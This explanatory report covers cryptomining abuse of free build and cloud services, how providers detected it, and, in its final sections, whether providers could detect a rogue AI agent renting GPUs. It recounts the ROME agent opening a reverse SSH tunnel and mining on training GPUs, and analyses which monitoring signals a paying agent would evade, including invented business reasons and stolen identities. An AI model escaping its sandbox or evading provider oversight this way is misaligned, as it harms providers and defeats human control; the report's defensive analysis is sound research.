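PurpleUrchin, the best-documented freejacking operation, mined in repositories it had created itself. Sysdig's researchers discovered it in 2022 without any provider's internal records. One of the company's tools flagged suspicious behaviour in a container image (the package of files from which a container starts) on the public library Docker Hub. The researchers looked further because the image and the account that published it had odd names full of eights, sevens and fours. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reports that they found more than 130 images, over 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 accounts at the hosting company Heroku and 900 at the build service Buddy.

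Each part of the operation ran in its own container, so the images showed how it worked. One container registered accounts. It controlled a real web browser, connected through network addresses around the world, and could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A second container received the confirmation emails, and a third sent mining commands to the finished accounts. The group could follow its earnings on a private web page, and its miners connected to a relay that the group ran.

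The group used each GitHub repository for only a day or two. Some disappeared while Sysdig was investigating, and the researchers couldn't tell whether GitHub had closed the accounts or the group had abandoned them after using up the free allowance. The providers may therefore have caught more of this mining than Morin's account suggests.

GitHub gave each free account 2,000 build minutes a month. Sysdig estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that a miner would need several thousand accounts, using about $103,000 of GitHub's resources, to earn $137. That works out to nearly 7,000 accounts earning about two cents each a month.

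These figures are rough. Sysdig calculated the $103,000 from what a customer would pay for GitHub's cheapest suitable machines, and GitHub's own costs were presumably lower. The $137 seems to be the value of one Monero coin, because Morin writes elsewhere in the report that mining one would cost a provider more than $100,000. PurpleUrchin was mining obscure currencies such as Tidecoin, so its income could have been quite different. But even if Sysdig underestimated the income tenfold, an account would earn only 20 cents a month, which is too little to justify filling in a registration form.

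Morin found the choice of currencies puzzling because the coins earned so little. She suggests the operation might have been a trial run for mining more valuable coins, an attempt to take over a small currency by controlling most of its hash rate, or a cover for something else, but she gives no evidence. The group may have chosen these coins because they suit ordinary processors and attract little attention. Almost any income would be profit, since someone else was paying for the machines.

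Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a second investigation in January 2023, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. Its researchers had obtained more than 250 gigabytes of data from the group's containers and logs of the group's access to its own systems. The report counts over 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku, and attributes the operation to a group in South Africa that Unit 42 calls Automated Libra. The data contained traces of the group from August 2019, and Unit 42 thought, with medium confidence, that the operation itself began in early 2020.

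The group created GitHub accounts fastest in November 2022, the month after Sysdig exposed it, at three to five a minute. That would be 4,300 to 7,200 a day if the system ran nonstop. Neither the publicity nor GitHub's checks on new users had stopped it by then. Unit 42 also found unpaid balances on some of the hosting accounts and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen card details. One of the largest balances was $190, far less than Ho's debts.

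Sysdig had found fewer than 3,000 accounts. Some of the 130,000 didn't exist yet when Sysdig published, but the gap still suggests that a competent outside investigation can miss most of an operation like this. However, Unit 42 counted the accounts the group had created and didn't measure how well they worked. If GitHub closed many of them within minutes, the group could have created thousands a day and mined very little.

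### What gives the accounts away

A freejacker has to use software to create and run thousands of accounts, so the accounts tend to resemble one another. Most of PurpleUrchin's early GitHub usernames combined the words "web", "linux" and "app" with long runs of the same few digits. The group later switched to random names but kept generating its mining jobs from a common template and running them in its own containers.

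Email addresses can be equally revealing. Netlify, a web-hosting company, investigated a mining campaign that ran in waves from September to November 2024 and involved about 3,200 addresses. Many email services let users add a plus sign and extra text to an address and still receive the mail in the same inbox. Once Netlify ignored the extra text, only 46 addresses remained, most of them at six domains. About three-quarters of the activity from these accounts came from cloud providers' networks, whereas most people sign up from home or work.

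The accounts also shared code and wallets. Netlify traced the mining programs to seven repositories and the proceeds to seven active wallets, which had received about $6,500 since July 2021. It estimated that the campaign cost the affected companies $20,000 to $30,000 in total for each month it was active. In a separate campaign, described in *The New Octocat Coin* by the cloud security company Aqua Security, the miner had copied the same repositories into several GitHub accounts. Aqua Security thinks the aim was to keep activity on each account low and to have spares if GitHub banned some of them. But the copies also made it possible to trace one account to another.

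Long jobs are another sign of mining. Aqua Security found mining jobs that each ran for six hours, the longest GitHub allowed. Developers want a build to finish quickly and usually have no use for the machine afterwards, but a miner earns money for every extra minute. A legitimate job can also reach the limit, for example if a programming error leaves it stuck, so a single six-hour job is weak evidence. Hundreds of six-hour jobs from new accounts all running the same code are very unlikely to be honest mistakes.

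In *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched GitHub repositories and build services' logs for the wallet addresses and pool names that a miner normally has to specify. They found 1,974 cases of mining on 11 mainstream build services, in 12 currencies. The cases involved 607 GitHub accounts but only 104 wallets, and the researchers grouped them into 30 campaigns. Together the miners earned more than $20,000 a month.

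The longest-running case lasted 33 months, even though these miners had left identifying text in repositories or logs that an outsider could search. The services did poorly, given that they had more information than the researchers. The search must also have missed some miners, because an operation that uses its own relay, as PurpleUrchin did, can keep the wallet and the pool's name out of the jobs.

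Honest users can form clusters too. A university class might open a hundred accounts on one email domain in the same week, and every student might copy the same exercise from the same repository. A service can avoid most wrongful bans by requiring several kinds of resemblance at once, or by checking what the jobs do, since a student's exercise rarely needs six hours of processor time. None of these investigations includes a false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge how many accounts a service could safely close on resemblance alone.

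### What the services changed

Most of the services that restricted free use explicitly blamed mining. Travis CI's *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020) also mentions people using its machines as relays for Tor, an anonymizing network. SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration* describes miners submitting huge numbers of jobs from dozens of accounts, which left ordinary users waiting in long queues. GitLab (2021) and Docker (2021) complained of higher costs and slower service. Heroku referred only to "fraud and abuse" when it announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans.

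| Service | When the change took effect | What changed for free users | Did it name mining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis CI | November 2020 | Open-source projects got about 1,000 free Linux minutes and had to apply for more | Yes |
| SourceHut | May 2021 | New users had to pay for builds; existing users had 30 days to start paying | Yes |
| GitLab | May 2021 | New users had to register a payment card to use GitLab's machines | Yes |
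| Docker | June 2021 | Free automated builds ended | Yes |
| Travis CI | October 2021 | New trial users had to register a payment card | Yes |
| Heroku | November 2022 | Free plans ended | No |

A card check makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. GitLab and Travis CI both tested each card with a one-dollar authorization that they didn't collect, so honest users lost nothing. Someone who wants a thousand accounts may need a thousand working card numbers, and a card used twice links the two accounts. The check can be beaten, as PurpleUrchin's use of fake or stolen cards shows. GitLab called it imperfect and expected to make abuse more difficult and expensive, but never to eliminate it completely.

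GitLab also made many smaller fixes, some of them to stop miners it had already identified from running more jobs. It made sure that blocking a user ended their running jobs and kept their scheduled jobs from starting, and that deleted accounts couldn't keep running jobs. From July 2021, it counted public projects in newly created groups and accounts towards a limit of 50,000 minutes, well above the ordinary free allowance of 400 minutes a month.

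Travis CI limited free use in 2020 and later found that it also needed a card check. After the 2020 change, it was confident that it had brought abuse of its open-source offer under control. By October 2021, miners were using its trial credit instead, presumably because that was still easy to exploit, and Travis CI complained that they were diverting its support staff and engineers from other work.

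The effect of these changes is hard to measure because cryptocurrency prices also affect how many people try to mine. Wayne Haber, a director of engineering at GitLab, told The Daily Swig that abuse rose and fell with both the services' countermeasures and coin prices. A drop in abuse after a service introduced card checks might therefore be partly due to lower coin prices.

### Whether detection cost too much

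One explanation for the end of so many free plans is that finding the miners took more work than the plans were worth. SourceHut fits this explanation best. It already had several measures against abuse, which it kept secret so that they would work, and it presented mandatory payment as an "easy measure" that would let its system administrators return to development. DeVault wrote that engineers across the industry had spent thousands of hours on the problem and were losing. The new rule affected about half of SourceHut's build service users, though the company promised free access to anyone who wrote to say they couldn't afford it. SourceHut's *What's cooking June 2021* (2021) confirmed that by June every user had to pay.

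Docker's experience fits less well. In April 2021, the hours its build machines ran rose to twice the usual level. By the end of the month Docker had closed about 10,000 accounts for mining, so it could evidently find miners in large numbers, but about 2,200 more appeared the following week. A banned miner could open a new account for free, so better detection would have solved the problem only if it caught each new account before the miner had used much computing power. In a case like this, charging for builds makes miners pay again after each ban.

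A company's size seems to affect whether it can keep a free plan. GitHub and GitLab both kept theirs, although GitHub had also spent thousands of hours fighting abuse and had introduced dozens of measures. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* attributes GitLab's decision to its size and notes that smaller services couldn't afford to do the same. A detector costs about as much to design for a thousand customers as for a million, so a large service can spend less per customer. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency* describes a later effort to monitor and detect abuse of its build machines more proactively, beyond the 2021 restrictions.

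Although Microsoft is far larger than GitLab, it stopped giving free build time to open-source projects on its Azure Pipelines service in February 2021. It directed those projects to GitHub Actions, which it also owns and where, according to The Record, staff were investing more in detecting abuse. Microsoft could therefore keep offering free builds while policing them on only one service.

Heroku said its product, engineering and security teams were spending an extraordinary amount of effort on abuse of the free plans, and told customers that it had made its decision after reviewing what managing the abuse would require. Miners were probably a large part of the problem, given the 100,723 accounts that Unit 42 later attributed to PurpleUrchin alone. But Heroku never confirmed this, and some free users may have been abusing the service in other ways.

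Companies can also have commercial reasons to end a free plan. Heroku wanted to focus on customers who would build their businesses on its service, and its free users now had to pay, at first from $7 a month. Docker offered its free users a 20% discount for upgrading. Travis CI announced its limits as part of a wider pricing change. It is easier to blame miners than to tell loyal users that they cost too much, and none of these companies published what it had spent on detection or what the free plan had brought in. Chen suspected, but could not show, that mining also led Shippable, another build service, to end its free plan.

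The evidence suggests that miners made free computing more expensive to offer, and that detection was only part of the expense. The services also lost machine time, made paying customers wait, and had to ban the same people repeatedly. Small services had the strongest reason to stop offering free computing, since their free users brought in no money directly and they had few engineers to spare.

Li and colleagues proposed a way to keep free plans without reliably identifying miners, which they consider very hard. Their system, Cijitter, inserts short delays into build jobs, targeting the steady, frequent memory use typical of mining. The delays harm mining far more than ordinary builds because a miner has to finish one task after another under time pressure. In the researchers' tests, mining became unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs took less than 10% longer. The remaining jobs slowed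 more, and a service would have to decide whether its honest users would accept that. But slowing an honest developer's job by mistake only makes them wait longer, rather than locking them out as a mistaken ban would.

Charging for builds doesn't keep out every miner either. An engineer at the build service CodeShip told The Record that miners sometimes paid the small fees for its accounts and then ran the machines at full capacity, because this was much cheaper than renting them from AWS. These miners are an exception to the rule that mining on rented machines loses money, probably because of how CodeShip priced its service. Providers set flat fees for customers who build software now and then, so anyone who keeps the machines busy all day gets far more computing power than the fee would normally buy. Charging by the minute removes this advantage, and Travis CI began charging its heaviest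 users this way in 2020.

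## Miners who had legitimate access or kept their use low

The miners at CodeShip paid their fees, so they left no unpaid bill that could expose them. Other miners were hard to notice because they had valid accounts on a university's computers, or because they broke into a machine and used only part of its computing power. These cases are the closest to quiet compute use, but most are poorly documented, and in several nobody has published how long the mining lasted.

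### Researchers and students with valid accounts

On a research cluster, users submit jobs to a shared queue. The institution pays for the machines, so users usually get no bill, and heavy load is normal because the cluster is built for large calculations. A researcher who mines there therefore avoids most of the signs that exposed the hijackers in Microsoft's and AWS's cases. However, the queue normally records which account ran each job and for how long, so an administrator who becomes suspicious can find the person quickly.

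In February 2014, someone at Harvard mined Dogecoin on the university's Odyssey cluster, which had 14,000 processor cores. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an email to users from James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing. He wrote that the operation had used "significant resources" to take part in a mining contest, and that the person had permanently lost access to all research computing.

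Cuff and his colleagues declined to comment further, so it isn't clear who noticed the mining or how. insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) adds that nobody knew how long the mining had lasted or how much it had earned. A Harvard biologist who invested in Dogecoin guessed that many days of mining that week could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands.

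A researcher funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) used far more. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014), for the six months to March 2014, describes bitcoin mining on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. According to Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins*, he used more than $150,000 of computing to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. That is $15 to $19 for each dollar mined, so he too would have lost heavily if he had paid for the computing.

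The researcher claimed to be testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests. He connected remotely, and the universities thought he might have tried to hide the mining. The inspector general's office learned of it from reports, presumably from the universities. The published figures measure how much he used, not for how long. *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer* (Alexander and Cohen, 2014) gives the title of the office's write-up, which recommended suspending him across the whole government.

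Felix's *Imperial student mines Dogecoins* (2014) describes a student at Imperial College London who mined more discreetly, on ordinary desktop terminals late at night, when few other people would have wanted them. Harvard's miner and the NSF researcher may have been caught because they used so much computing power, so their cases give little idea of how long someone like the student could continue.

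### Customers who paid to mine Chia

Mining on rented machines usually loses money, but in 2021 a coin called Chia attracted paying customers to several hosting companies. Chia rewards people for disk space instead of for guesses, and more space gives a better chance of a reward. A miner first fills disks with specially computed data (plotting), then keeps the data and uses it to answer the network's challenges (farming).

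Hetzner, a large German hosting company, noticed a sudden increase in orders for its servers with big hard drives. TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining* reports that the company then banned cryptocurrency mining because it feared that mining Chia would wear out its drives. Chia's creator, Bram Cohen, replied that the talk of ruined drives was mostly wrong.

Scaleway, a French provider, saw the effects on all its products, from storage to dedicated servers. It banned plotting on solid-state drives, saying this could destroy them within weeks, and announced that it would bill customers for the drives they ruined. It allowed farming on dedicated servers and some storage services. Customers who wanted to farm on its object storage, which holds large numbers of files, had to ask the sales team first.

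These customers paid, and a single order for a large disk would have looked ordinary. Hetzner noticed them because many people ordered the same thing at once, much as AWS noticed the 2025 campaign by comparing accounts. Scaleway announced that its teams were monitoring Chia activity but didn't explain how they recognized it. Plotting should be fairly easy to find because it writes to a disk constantly. Farming should be harder to find because the disks are full but mostly idle, like those holding a backup.

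### The Solana validators at Hetzner

On 2 November 2022, Hetzner blocked customers who were running validators for the Solana network, in the largest known removal of paying cryptocurrency users. A validator checks transactions and votes on new blocks. Its vote is weighted by its stake, the coins its owner and supporters have committed to it, so it doesn't need to guess hashes. Validators aren't miners in the usual sense, but Hetzner treated them as miners.

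Customers had some reason to be unsure what Hetzner's rule covered. The October 2021 version of its general terms (*Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen*) prohibits applications for mining cryptocurrencies and lists mining, farming and plotting as examples, but doesn't mention validators. In August 2022, Hetzner announced on Reddit that the ban covered anyone who ran even one node, a computer that takes part in a cryptocurrency's network. The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022) reports that the company knew it had many Ethereum users and was still discussing what to do about them.

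More than 1,000 Solana validators went offline within hours when Hetzner banned them. Hetzner told one customer to remove everything related to Solana before it would unlock the account, according to CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022). The Solana Foundation (2023) reported that nearly all the validators were running again at other data centres within a few days, so the ban mostly moved them to other companies.

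Hetzner hasn't explained how it found the Solana validators it blocked, and it didn't immediately respond to questions for The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. It could have identified them without measuring anything on their machines, because validators have to be reachable by other computers on the network and their internet addresses are public. Each address belongs to a numbered network that reveals the hosting company. The Solana Foundation uses this information to calculate how much stake each data centre hosts.

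ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* (2022) reports that Sam Padilla, a developer at Google Cloud, tracked Solana's validators throughout August 2022 and found about 40% of them at Hetzner, so many had probably been running there for at least two months before the block. To find them, Hetzner only had to match their public addresses against its customer records or filter its traffic for Solana's protocol. Neither method would find a customer who didn't reveal what the machine was doing.

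### Intruders who limited their load

Some intruders limit their mining, and therefore their income, to avoid attention. In early 2018, the security company RedLock found a miner in Tesla's AWS account. The intruder had entered through an administration console with no password, kept processor use low and concealed the mining server's address. RedLock's researchers found the miner because they were looking for unprotected consoles, not because of its processor use. Tesla secured the console soon after they reported it, but nobody has publicly established how long the miner had been running.

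In May 2020, research centres in several European countries shut down supercomputers after intruders logged in with stolen credentials. A security team serving European research computing linked some of the intrusions to Monero mining and reported a case in which the miner ran only at night. Like the student at Imperial, this intruder used the machines when fewer people were likely to be watching. Edinburgh's supercomputer centre described its incident as a breach of the machines users log in through, which suggests that heavy load was not the first clue there. The public accounts don't establish when the mining began.

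A longer-running campaign targeted Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that for at least seven months, intruders had been taking over Ray clusters exposed to the internet. They mined on some of the clusters and stole data and passwords from others. Ray's developer disputed that the software had a flaw, since it was designed for closed networks. As a result, many security scanners raised no alarm.

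In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, which may have begun more than a year earlier. The intruders limited their miners to part of the processor's capacity and hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. Owners of AI clusters expect their GPUs to be busy, so they have little reason to investigate high usage, and in this case they might not have seen it at all. A provider that measured power draw from outside the machine could still have noticed that a supposedly idle GPU was working.

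RedLock and Oligo were outsiders who noticed miners the owners had missed, and neither had access to the provider's internal records. AWS or another provider may have detected some of the same miners and warned the customers privately. If so, not every owner acted on the warnings.

### What the terms allow

A provider can object to a paying miner only if its terms forbid mining. Microsoft has banned mining on its cloud without written approval since late 2022. It said at the time that mining can disrupt its services and often accompanies fraud. It also said it might approve mining for testing and for research into detection. Google and AWS also require written approval.

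Hetzner's general terms ban mining, offer no way to get approval, and allow the company to block the customer's access. Its *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* repeats the ban for virtual machines. myLoc, another German host, is stricter about enforcement. Its *Terms of service for products* state that it will treat mining as deliberate and block the service immediately, without further notice.

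A provider could also limit processor load instead of banning mining. Nitrado's *Additional Terms and Conditions for marbis GmbH* (2017) prohibited mining that exceeded average processor use. Such a rule would suit a service like CodeShip, where miners paid small fees and kept the machines fully busy, but a miner who kept the load low enough would not violate it.

Bans like these discourage honest customers from mining, but they don't show that the provider looks for miners among its paying customers. The myLoc terms apply only once the company becomes aware of the mining, and they don't require it to search.

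### Whether providers find miners who pay

No large cloud provider appears to have published a case in which it found a paying miner through technical monitoring alone. Hetzner could have found the Solana validators on a public list, and it learned of Chia mining through its orders. AWS and Google have described their detectors mainly as services for customers whose machines have been hijacked. CodeShip's engineer knew about paying miners, but The Record didn't make clear how the company first found them.

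Hetzner does appear to monitor paying customers automatically for scanning other people's networks, which its cloud agreement prohibits alongside mining. Ralph, in *Hetzner Netscan False Positives*, a discussion among Tor relay operators, mentions occasional mistaken warnings of a "possible netscan". He considers them a small nuisance from a company that is trying to act responsibly. Hetzner evidently accepts some false alarms about paying customers, though scanning can harm other networks and bring complaints, which mining doesn't.

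Providers may be able to find paying miners despite the lack of published cases. A connection to a known pool looks the same whether or not the customer pays, and so does a mining program in memory. Providers may also keep their successes private, as SourceHut did with its defences, to avoid teaching miners what to change. But they have less reason to look for miners who pay, because those miners bring in revenue. Paying even part of his bills seems to have given Ho more time.

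### Why the known cases give no detection rate

All these miners are known because someone found them or because they talked. A miner who used little computing power, either paid for it or had a valid account, and then stopped would not appear in any news report. Because of this survivorship problem, we can't tell from the known cases how many miners went undetected. If 20 quiet miners are known, the total could be 22, which would make the detection rate about 90%, or 2,000, which would make it 1%.

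Dwell time, the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery, is an unreliable basis for estimating the rate. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. That figure covers all kinds of intrusion, including ransomware, where the attackers announce themselves to get paid. It also leaves out every intrusion that nobody discovered.

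Average dwell time can be misleading because it leaves out the miners who were never caught. Suppose that every quiet miner stops after 60 days, and that a provider has the same chance q of noticing each miner on any given day. The share it catches is 1 − (1 − q)^60. If q is 2%, the provider catches about 70% of the miners, after 24 days on average. If q is one in 10,000, it catches only 0.6%, after 30 days on average. The average dwell times are similar, although the first provider catches over a hundred times as many miners.

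Long-running cases are more informative, because each one shows that mining can go unstopped for at least that long. PurpleUrchin probably ran for more than two years before Sysdig exposed it, even though its activity was conspicuous. The 33-month case on the build services and the seven months of intrusions into Ray clusters are further examples. But we can't tell from a few long cases what share of miners last that long.

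### Evidence that could limit the unknown number

Mining pools provide some independent evidence, because many let anyone look up what a wallet has earned. In 2019, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected wallet addresses from more than a million samples of mining malware, checked their earnings at pools, and linked over 4.4% of all Monero to illegal mining. The true share was probably higher, since they could count only wallets from malware that someone had already captured. The most important limitation for a cloud provider is that pool earnings don't show whether a machine was a rented server or an infected home computer.

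The size of a currency also limits how much cloud computing its miners could be using. Monero's network creates about 0.6 new coins every two minutes, or 432 a day. In 2022 tests, Sysdig found that mining one coin on rented machines cost about $11,000. If every new coin had come from the cloud at that cost, the miners would have used about $4.8 million of computing a day. The real amount must be much smaller, because many people mine Monero on their own computers. This limit is too high to help any one provider, and it doesn't cover other currencies.

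A provider could do better by searching its own machines twice with unrelated methods, such as analyzing network traffic and measuring power draw. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If the first search finds n₁ miners, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. If the searches found 50 and 40 miners, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be about 200, and both searches would have missed about 120 of them. The estimate would probably be too low, because a miner who uses very little is hard to find with either method. No provider has published such a comparison.

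Outsiders could estimate how many Ethereum nodes Hetzner's customers ran without relying on Hetzner to catch anyone, which is rare for this kind of use. In August 2022, when Hetzner confirmed that these nodes broke its terms, it hosted about 16% of the Ethereum nodes that ran at hosting companies. The share was still 12% in November, when it blocked the Solana validators. Some of the decline may have come from customers who left voluntarily. Hetzner knew about these users and could have looked up their addresses, so most stayed online because it had not acted against them, not because they were hard to find.

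## What these signals would show of an AI agent that pays for steady GPU use

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a case in which a mining alert led investigators to an AI agent. The researchers were training the agent, called ROME, when the company's cloud firewall flagged traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. ROME ran on servers its developers had set up to train it and paid for nothing, so it resembles a hijacker more than a paying AI agent. But the case is the most direct published evidence of how a provider's ordinary defences respond when an AI agent misuses GPUs.

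### ROME and the firewall alerts

ROME has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The researchers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. Many of the tasks involved programming, so ROME could use tools and run code inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems.

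Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic consistent with mining. The researchers first suspected misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder from outside. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, which a configuration error wouldn't easily explain.

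The researchers then compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. The task prompts didn't include instructions to do any of this, and ROME didn't need to do it to complete the tasks.

In the most striking instance, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, and a reverse tunnel uses an outgoing connection to let the outside computer send commands back in. The researchers also found ROME mining cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training, which took computing power away from the training and raised its cost.

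Their account of the incident omits the coin, the mining pool, the wallet address, the amount mined, the dates and how long the mining lasted. Without the wallet address, readers can't tell who would have received the coins.

The account doesn't reproduce ROME's commands either, so a more ordinary explanation is possible. An agent that installs software from the internet to solve a programming task could install a package in which someone else has hidden a miner, and malicious packages sometimes open tunnels too. That would fit the researchers' finding that ROME started the relevant steps, but they believe the behaviour emerged as a side effect of the training.

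The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes further than the researchers' account, which describes an agent that reached beyond its sandbox, but not one that copied itself to other machines or escaped its developers' control. Axios reports that the researchers tightened restrictions in response. They also created tasks with hidden security traps, such as a code-editing job that tempts the agent to change protected system files, and prepared examples of safe behaviour for later training.

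### What an outside provider would have known

A provider that rented servers to an unrelated AI company would have had the alerts but not the training logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what cloud providers know about their customers and how regulators could use it. Providers usually can't keep or inspect customers' code and data, including training logs.

Such a provider would probably have concluded that an intruder had broken into the customer's server, as ROME's developers first suspected. It would have warned the customer, and that might well have been enough to end the mining, because the customer had the logs and a strong reason to stop it. If the customer were a paying agent, the warning would go to the agent, and nobody else would be looking at the account.

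ROME was also easy to spot. If it had used the same GPUs to run another language model and had contacted no unusual addresses, the firewall would have had little to flag, and the developers might have noticed only that training was slow.

### Three agents, signal by signal

The table compares three hypothetical agents. The mining agent uses machines that its developer or another customer pays for, much as ROME did. The stealing agent runs a language model on hijacked accounts or on accounts it opened with stolen cards. The paying agent runs the same language model on a steady number of GPUs in its own account and pays every bill.

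| Signal | Mining agent | Stealing agent | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a mining pool | Strong: it needs the pool to earn regularly | None: running a model requires no pool | None: running a model requires no pool |
| Mining code in memory | Strong if a scanner is on and can read the memory | None: it runs ordinary AI software | None: it runs ordinary AI software |
| GPU load, power and counters | Fair: mining has a recognizable pattern, but there are few tests on GPUs | Weak: many customers do AI work | Weak: many customers do AI work |
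| Sudden orders and quota requests | Strong if it orders machines, none if it uses running ones | Strong: it has little time before someone closes the account | Weak: it can start small and grow slowly |
| Unusual sign-ins | Strong only if it has hijacked an account | Strong for a hijacked account, weak for a new one | Weak: the account has no earlier owner to compare it with |
| Bills and card disputes | Fair: the payer may notice higher costs | Strong but late: the owner complains or a payment fails | None: it pays on time |
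| Resemblance to other accounts | Strong if it mines on many accounts | Strong if it uses one script on many accounts | Weak unless it runs several accounts with one provider |

The paying agent produces none of the signals that work best for detecting miners. The remaining signals are weak evidence because honest customers routinely produce them too.

Unlike hijackers, a paying agent has no reason to order machines in a rush. It could rent one GPU server and add another every few months, as a small company with growing sales might. If the provider questioned a request for more quota, the agent would need a believable business reason, which current language models can easily write. Charles Parks, who also had unpaid bills to explain, satisfied at least one provider for a while with an invented training company.

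Traffic records might help by showing which side starts each connection, something mining detectors don't look for. When a company serves a chatbot, outside users start most of the connections. An agent that uses a model for its own purposes would start most of its connections itself, to websites, payment services and other hosts. The provider could notice this without reading any content. But companies also run their own agents on rented GPUs, for research or customer service, and their traffic would look much the same.

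An agent that copies itself would be easier to notice if all the copies rented from one provider. They would probably use the same set-up script, and AWS linked hijacked accounts in 2025 through that kind of similarity. If each copy rented from a different provider, no provider would see more than one of them. Developers could split a training run in the same way, so Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports that regulators can combine across providers. Their recommendation is meant for very large training runs, though, and comparing every small GPU account across the industry would be a much bigger job.

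### Why so few correct alerts

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if paying agents were rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 tenants who rent GPUs. Its detector flags 99.7% of the paying agents (its sensitivity) and 0.3% of the other tenants (its false-positive rate), which is about as accurate as MineGuard was under the easiest conditions.

If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the base rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

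sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies this formula to invented numbers of miners and paying agents.

| | 2,000 miners | 10 paying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Correct alerts | 1,994 | about 10 |
| False alarms | 294 | about 300 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 87% | 3% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the number of tenants it is looking for has changed. For 87% of alerts to be correct with just ten agents, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about one in 68,000, roughly 200 times lower than the detector's. If there were no paying agents, the provider would still get about 300 alerts, all of them false.

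A 3% success rate could be workable, because a large provider could investigate 310 accounts if it had a good way to pick out the ten agents. To confirm mining, it can probe the suspected pool, but there is no equivalent server to probe for a paying agent. The provider can ask the customer what the machines are for, but a language model can answer that question.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes a detector for paying agents. The classifiers that researchers have tested on GPUs identify only the type of work being run. If half the 100,000 tenants were running AI models, a perfect classifier for AI work would flag 50,000 tenants, and only one in 5,000 of those would be a paying agent. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a provider must report its suspicions to a regulator. At that rate, the provider in the example would wrongly report about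 5,000 customers.

Correctly identifying the workload is also less useful to the provider when it is AI, because running a language model doesn't break the terms of service by itself, as mining often does. The provider would need some further reason to close the account, such as false registration details or use of the machines to attack someone.

### Agents without money or a name

The paying agent in the table has lawful income and an account it can keep, but real agents may have trouble getting either. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, one GPU costs about $26,000 a year, and the agent would have to earn that much online in addition to covering its other expenses. An agent that fell short might use stolen cards instead, and the provider's fraud checks would then apply to it.

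This is a good reason to expect few paying agents for now, but it may weaken as models improve. In the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tests, obtaining money and computing power was among the things models did best. Better models should find it easier to earn $26,000 legitimately and would then have less need to steal, so providers could lose the fraud signals just as agents became more capable.

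An agent also needs a name for the account and a way to pay. Most cards and bank accounts belong to a person or a company. The agent might manage without them at a seller that caters to software, such as io.net, or at a host that takes bitcoin. Elsewhere it might use those of its developer, a willing helper, or a stranger whose details it has obtained. People often discover identity theft when they receive a bill or a demand for an unpaid debt. If the agent opened an account in a stranger's name and paid promptly with money it had earned, the stranger might never find out. Matthew Ho used another person's identity at AWS for about 12 weeks, even though bills were going unpaid.

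Providers could also notice an agent for other reasons. ROME tried to reach internal machines and opened a tunnel, and either could have drawn attention even if it had never mined. An agent that broke into other people's computers, sent spam or ran frauds would prompt complaints, and a provider could close its account without knowing that an AI was responsible. The agents people worry about most might well do such things eventually, which is a serious reason for optimism.

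But the complaints might arrive only after the harm, and closing one account wouldn't reveal copies of the agent elsewhere. Parks twice moved to a new account within a day of a suspension. The agents that providers catch this way will also be little evidence of how many others stay quiet, because of the same survivorship problem that affects the known cases of mining.

### Checking who the customer is

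Since the workload reveals so little, a provider could check the customer instead. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. They focus mainly on foreign militaries and developers of the most powerful models, but they also mention, in a footnote, an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires more computing power, for instance to copy itself. They want providers to ensure that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity.

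This check tests whether a responsible person is behind the account, which is what distinguishes an honest customer from a paying agent. It works the same way whether the customer mines, trains a model or runs some unforeseen workload. It also doesn't require the provider to read memory or guess what a power reading means.

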